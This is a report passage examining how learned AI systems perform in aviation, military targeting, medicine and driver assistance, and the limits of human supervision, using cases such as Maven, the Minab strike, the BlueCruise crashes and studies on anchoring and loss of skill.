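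These tests show that a total score can overstate how much a model uses the evidence. They do not show that models cannot read medical images. GPT-5 did better with the images than without them, and newer models have appeared since. Microsoft's later diagnostic study avoids part of the problem because its system has to request findings and name the disease without a list of options. A hospital could check for the rest by removing or replacing key evidence in its own cases. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the system is not safe to rely on, however high its score.

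### Where aviation uses learned systems

Autopilots fly airliners for much of a typical flight, but they follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Machine-learning components are mostly used for work on the ground, trials and research.

| Function | Learned component | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance needs and traffic flows | Yes | In use, with people acting on the predictions |
| Helping tower controllers see when a runway is clear | Yes | Trial at Heathrow, begun in 2019 |
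| Directing air traffic | Yes | Research in simulated British airspace |
| Finding runways and other aircraft with cameras | Yes | Flight tests |
| Flying a fighter jet | Yes | Test flights with safety pilots on board |
| Avoiding collisions between airliners | No | Approved and in use |
| Landing a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated | No | Approved since 2020 |

ACAS X, the newest approved family of collision avoidance systems, relies on tables of advice. Engineers build a model of how aircraft are likely to move, and a computer uses it to calculate the best advice for each situation in advance, rather than learning from examples. This is easy to miss because researchers so often use collision avoidance to demonstrate neural networks. The ACAS Xu networks described in the section on engineering are research versions that compress such a table.

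Few networks have been approved, partly because of how regulators check software. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement, and reviewers can read the code to confirm that it meets the requirement. Nobody can do this with a network's millions of learned numbers. Around 2020, Mark Roboff, who chaired an international committee on AI standards for aviation, wrote that existing standards offered no clear way to certify neural networks (Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety*). The committee had more than 500 members and planned to finish a standard by the autumn of 2022. The standard was still a draft in 2025, the year by which European regulators had hoped to certify the first AI component.

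Roboff proposed treating a network like a human pilot. Examiners require a pilot to have suitable training and then watch the pilot fly a test, called a check ride, without studying the pilot's neurons. For a network, the training data would correspond to flight school and a set of simulated tests to the check ride.

The analogy between pilots and networks has a weakness, because networks may not generalise as people do. When a pilot passes 30 exercises, the examiner can draw on long experience of how people learn and fail, and can reasonably expect someone who handles one engine failure to handle a slightly different one. For a network, by the 3/n rule, 30 passes with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

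The fighter tests show the same problem. In 2022 and 2023 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA made 21 test flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16 flown by learned software, some of them in mock combat against a piloted F-16. DARPA said that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, an impressive result in a task that changes from second to second. But even 21 flights without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14% per flight, and the team kept changing the software between flights.

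Aviation has deployed few neural networks because regulators do not yet have an accepted way to tell a safe network from a dangerous one, so their scarcity does not mean they would fly badly. Airlines also have less to gain from them than road users do, because a new component has to match one of the safest transport systems in the world, whereas a robotaxi competes with ordinary drivers. Airliners have hardly used learned flight controls, so the absence of crashes caused by them is not evidence that they are safe. Aviation has mostly avoided the four limits by keeping learned components away from decisions that could bring down an aircraft.

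### Ninety per cent sure, 25% right

Armed forces have deployed learned systems more readily, but publish much less about how well they work. Two sets of figures are widely quoted.

The first comes from an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Major General Daniel Simpson described it at a public event in December 2021, and the news site Defense One reported his remarks. The developers had trained the program to find a single missile in images from one sensor at a slanted angle. When they gave it images of several missiles, taken by another sensor from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time.

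In Simpson's account, the 90% was the program's confidence in its answers and the 25% was its accuracy, though people often retell the story as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. This makes the failure more dangerous in one respect. If the program marks 100 objects as missiles with 90% confidence, an operator will expect about ten mistakes but get 75. A safeguard that sends only low-confidence answers to human review would miss all 75 mistakes.

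The test is a clear example of brittleness, since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed. But Simpson gave only a rough figure, and the Air Force has not published the number of images or the design of the program. The result shows that one system failed badly five years ago after one change in conditions, but it does not give a failure rate for military AI.

Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. According to figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

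That drop fits the earlier experiments that added snow and fog to photographs. But Bloomberg gave no figure for soldiers in snow, so the comparison does not show how much more brittle Maven was than people. The figures also leave out false alarms, which matter at least as much when the result can be a missile strike. Maven has changed since 2024, and no comparable figures for the current version are public.

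### AI-assisted targeting in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported on the Israeli military's use of commercial AI models to search and translate intercepted messages. An intelligence officer described errors in machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the software confused a word for part of a rocket launcher with the word for "payment", and the person checking the translation missed the mistake at first. This is a perceptual limitation involving language rather than images. The report gave examples but no error rate, so readers cannot tell from it how often such mistakes led to a strike.

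The most serious case in the public record is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation published that September, reports that the strike killed at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target and that the military had relied on outdated data and satellite images. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the role of AI remains unresolved (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

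Some accounts go further than the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, blames AI in its headline, but its text lists old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. A month after the strike, before Bloomberg's findings, a Ukrainian drone developer called it an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

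None of the four limits has been established as the cause. The software might have misread an image, or correctly processed an outdated record that could have misled a human analyst just as easily. To tell which happened, investigators would need to publish what data Maven received, what it recommended and with how much confidence, and what checks people made afterwards.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second AI check could catch mistakes like the one at Minab if it used newer or separate information, but probably not if it drew on the same outdated record.

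*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is an investigation of the early use of AI targeting in Somalia, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This counts against the claim that AI made those strikes more precise, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which alone could have increased the harm.

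The public record contains too little information to judge whether AI-assisted targeting kills more or fewer civilians than targeting without it. Nobody outside the military knows how many recommendations these systems make, how many are wrong or how many of the mistakes people catch. The cases that journalists have uncovered are compatible with either a low or a high error rate.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

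Snow can hide tanks from an AI system by chance, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which the system fails and create them deliberately. The 2022 National Academies committee warned that adversaries might exploit AI's weaknesses in this way.

Suppose a network identifies 60% of tanks in clear weather and 30% in snow, and snow falls on one day in ten. Its average accuracy is 57%. If the enemy moves tanks only when it snows, accuracy falls to 30%, although neither the weather nor the software has changed. In the first section's worked example, an enemy who made every case unfamiliar would raise the error rate from 9.6% to 40%.

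Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes in a 2023 book how engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a system to detect people, using US Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, one dressed as a fir tree, and two approached under a cardboard box, which a human guard would probably have found suspicious.

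People can be fooled too. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to mislead German commanders about where they would invade. Disguise also hampers the enemy, since a soldier in a box moves slowly and sees little. But a trick that works against one copy of a network will probably work against all of them.

The 3/n rule and the estimate of new surprises are also less reliable against an enemy, because both assume that conditions stay the same. A thousand successful detections are weak evidence of future performance once the enemy learns what the network misses. Tests in which a separate team, with time and a budget, tries to defeat the system would provide more useful evidence, but hardly any detailed results from such tests are public.

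## Can human operators make up for the limits?

A 2022 National Academies committee expected AI to perform badly in novel situations, so it concluded that people would have to do substantial parts of some tasks themselves. But the same chapter of its report lists ways people do worse when they work with automation. They misunderstand it, stop paying attention to it, repeat its mistakes and lose the skills they need to work without it. The committee called for research into making teams of people and AI work, and did not claim that people could already make up for what AI lacks.

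### How an operator falls out of the loop

Operators who supervise automation can fall out of the loop, meaning that they become slow to notice or understand a problem. Suppose an operator who used to set a pipeline's pumps and valves by hand now watches software do it. The operator used to have to read the pressure gauges, because every decision depended on them. Now the operator has nothing to decide for hours at a time, becomes less engaged and starts on other work.

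Situation awareness, the subject of Endsley's research, declines when an operator only watches software run a pipeline. An operator who has not noticed a slowly rising pressure reading cannot work out that a valve is sticking or foresee a leak, and so detects the problem late. When an alarm sounds, the operator has to reconstruct the last hour before doing anything useful, and the workload jumps from almost nothing to more than one person can handle. Over months, the operator also loses practice at running the pipeline, and new staff who have only watched the software may never learn to run it.

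The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate her three ironies in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. The more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its operator becomes. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave them the tasks the designers don't know how to automate, often without adequate support. And companies automate a job because a machine does it more reliably or cheaply than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is working.

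In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley summarizes the research since then as an "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation is and the more it does, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding or working with the automation. The count does not show how many accidents automation prevented.

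Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can make a system safer. Suppose the pipeline software fails 100 times a year and the operator catches 80 of the failures, so 20 get through. A better version fails 10 times a year and the operator, now less attentive, catches only 4, so 6 get through. The pipeline is safer, even though the share of failures the operator catches has fallen from 80% to 40%. The danger is that the company may still assume the operator catches 80%.

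### What AI adds to the problem

Endsley's first irony of AI is that it is still not very intelligent, and the other four concern the people who work with it.

People understand a system less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Operators learn what to expect from software by watching it, but a learned system has no readable rules, and an update can change its behaviour without their knowing. More capable AI also weakens people's ability to compensate for its shortcomings. People who feel unsure of a situation normally slow down and look around, but they are poor judges of their own awareness. In one study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

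The fourth irony is that people often have the job of correcting an AI system's biases, even though they cannot see them and the system's advice affects their own judgement. They tend to anchor on the advice, taking it as a starting point and then looking for information that confirms or contradicts it. An inspector who has read the software's verdict of "sound pipe" examines the photograph differently from one who has not. The inspector's judgement is then no longer independent of the software's, so the inspector is likely to repeat the software's error.

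Fifth, natural language makes AI output harder to assess. People usually judge information by its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it. A chatbot that blends many sources into one confident-sounding paragraph removes those cues, although links to the sources can restore some.

### When the advice is wrong

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured anchoring in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. With correct suggestions, all groups of radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%, so even the most experienced lost almost half their accuracy. That group had only five radiologists,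 and real screening software should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

Software that predicts emergencies in intensive care can worsen nurses' judgment when its predictions are misleading. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated how worried they were about patients in ten past cases. The cases came with an AI prediction, notes highlighting relevant data, both or neither. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

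Misleading predictions led the participants to misjudge some cases that nurses found easy when they worked alone. The software had trouble with these cases, so in principle the nurses and the software could have covered for each other. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Nearly all the participants were students. The experiment also does not show how often a hospital would encounter the worst predictions, because the researchers wanted to cover good, mediocre and bad ones. But it is direct evidence against assuming that a person will notice when the software is wrong.

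### Skill after months with AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done there without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the six-point drop is about 2 to 10 points.

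The doctors were experienced, so the result is worrying. But the researchers did not assign procedures to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The study also cannot show whether the loss is permanent. If the loss is real, a hospital whose AI fails for a day may be worse off than before it bought the system.

### Two drivers who did not look up

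Hands-free driving systems steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches for anything they miss, a task Bainbridge thought people did badly. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives unusually precise data on two drivers who failed at it in the BlueCruise crashes with stationary vehicles described earlier. The crashes killed three people in total.

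The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds at nearly 75 miles per hour. A driver ahead of him swerved around it, but he never braked. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the console, where he was following directions to a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. Between these looks, he glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and finally 0.2 seconds.

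BlueCruise monitors the driver's eyes with a camera, and had warned him twice in those 30 seconds. But each short glance at the road reset its timer, so in the last five seconds the software rated him as attentive. Expectation probably mattered too. The NTSB cites experiments in which people saw brief clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could recognise one in less than half a second. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. Hazards are nearly always rare for someone supervising reliable automation, too.

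The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation, because the driver was speeding and impaired by alcohol. She was also probably looking at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position, the monitoring software recorded the driver as looking at the road.

Crash investigations leave out the drivers who looked up in time, so they cannot show whether partial automation is harmful on average. The NTSB also cites a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which Nissan and BMW models with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars that had only features such as automatic emergency braking. Those cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. But *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports that the NTSB's chair called such systems "convenience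 features rather than safety enhancements" and that the board said its concerns applied across the industry.

Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, has been shown to reduce crashes. It monitors the road while a person drives, and each is better suited to that role. The Kenyan clinics in the previous section likewise used AI to check clinicians' work.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two combined. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores, so that results from different tasks, such as making diagnoses and detecting fake reviews, can be compared. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better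 (g = −0.23).

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments had people use an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
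| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

This could support the 2022 committee's view, because a person who is better than AI in novel situations should improve its results there. The evidence is limited and discouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who tested people and AI on cases unlike the AI's training data. On three tasks, people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. None of the tasks was a safety-critical operation, so trained pilots or nurses might have done better.

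In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the earlier analysis to cover generative AI, using mostly new experiments. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some details may be wrong. The main finding is more credible because it closely matches that of the earlier, conventional analysis.

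Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases, and access to GPT-4 made little difference to their scores. Doctors who could use it had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, though the researchers had written its instructions carefully and the cases came with the relevant facts already collected.

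The way clinicians and AI work together can affect the result. In 2025 Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI system assess a case separately, then had the AI compare the two answers and point out disagreements. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so there was still no sign that the clinicians improved on it.

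### When supervision makes results worse

A supervisor can do harm as well as good, by overruling decisions that were right. Suppose an AI system has error rate e, and its supervisor corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions. The final error rate is

0.5e + 0.02 × (1 − e).

| AI's error rate | Errors the supervisor misses | Correct decisions wrongly overruled | Final error rate |
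|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 2% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 2% | 2% |

Supervision stops helping when e falls below 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 4%. If the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only a fifth of the errors, that point rises to about 9%.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an AI error does ten times as much harm as overruling a correct decision, the same supervisor is worth having until the AI's error rate drops to about 0.4%. Missing an error is often that much worse when overruling means stopping a machine, but less often when it means choosing a different drug.

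A supervisor's value also depends on how brittle the system is. In the first section's worked example, the system is wrong on 2% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. This supervisor would raise the error rate on familiar cases to 3% and cut the rate on unfamiliar ones to 21%. With 20% of cases unfamiliar, the overall error rate would fall from 9.6% to 6.6%. Supervision is therefore most valuable where AI is most brittle, provided the supervisor can still catch half the errors in unfamiliar cases, which the studies of wrong advice give reason to doubt.

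### Better displays and training

Endsley's main remedy is transparency: showing operators in real time what the system detects, what it is about to do and how well it can handle the current situation. She cites two reviews of many experiments in which such displays improved situation awareness and reduced out-of-the-loop problems. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In 2026 they found that explanations were associated with larger gains for people using AI over people working alone, though this may reflect other features of those experiments. A display can help only operators who are looking at it, and it can mislead them if the system's confidence is wrong, as with the Air Force program whose confidence was 90% but whose accuracy was 25%.

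Training has a similar limit, because operators can understand a system and still misuse it. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends training operators on a system's limits and retraining them after every software update. That would help operators who misunderstand the system, but the San Antonio driver seems to have understood BlueCruise well. He had owned the car since it was new and had driven it more than 11,000 miles. He knew he was meant to watch the road but didn't. Regular practice without AI addresses lost skill more directly, though operators give up the AI's help while they practice.

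Better monitoring of the operator may help more. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating body, gives its top ratings only to cars that detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. A glance back resets the count only if it lasts at least 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit. The society also wants companies to test people and AI together, including in cases where the AI fails and the operator is distracted. Morey and colleagues run such tests and concede that they are slower and more expensive than testing software alone.

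### Handing over whole cases

Some designs no longer require anyone to watch continuously. A robotaxi, for example, can request help from a remote worker when it detects something unusual. This avoids the boredom of constant monitoring, but it depends on the car recognising that it needs help. The worker also starts with no situation awareness and must build it from a few camera views, often in seconds. This can lead to mistakes, as when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no signals on. Many cars may also request help at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

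When there is more time, the machine can pass on the whole case instead of a question. The inspector from an earlier section is right on 90% of familiar cases and 80% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and the inspector decides all flagged cases without seeing the AI's answer, so can't anchor on it. The overall error rate is then 6.3%, slightly lower than with the supervisor who checks everything, and the inspector handles only 22% of the cases.

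Experiments offer some support for dividing work between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in a 2026 analysis when people and AI did different parts of a task, though they warn that the link may not be causal. The Swedish breast-screening trial also divided the work, using AI to choose which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

In very fast operations, people may be able to intervene only after an error. The National Academies committee calls this being "on the loop". Nobody expects the supervisor to prevent an individual error, but the supervisor can switch the system off or change how it behaves. Intervening afterwards limits how often a failure recurs but does not protect the first person it harms. Waymo intervened in this way when it withdrew its cars from freeways.

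### Are people the problem?

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human-factors engineering, their own field, has treated operators as unreliable machine parts since the 1950s and tried to make them more uniform through training, procedures, design and automation. They object that variability keeps systems working, because designers never fully know the conditions of real work. In one study they cite, anaesthetists had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. In the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018, the pilots had to deal with software nobody had told them about.

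Investigators study the driver who did not look up, but rarely count the times when an operator prevented an accident. Examples of successful improvisation help correct this bias, but they have the opposite one. A supervisor who is free to correct half of an AI's errors might also overrule 2% of its correct decisions, and judging whether that freedom is worthwhile requires counting both.

They reject the assumption that designers can move tasks between people and machines without changing the rest of the work, and this criticism also applies to dividing up cases. An inspector who sees mostly unusual stretches of pipe may gradually forget what ordinary pipe looks like. The 80% accuracy in the example above came from someone who still did the whole job, so a company that divides the work this way would have to measure accuracy again a year later.
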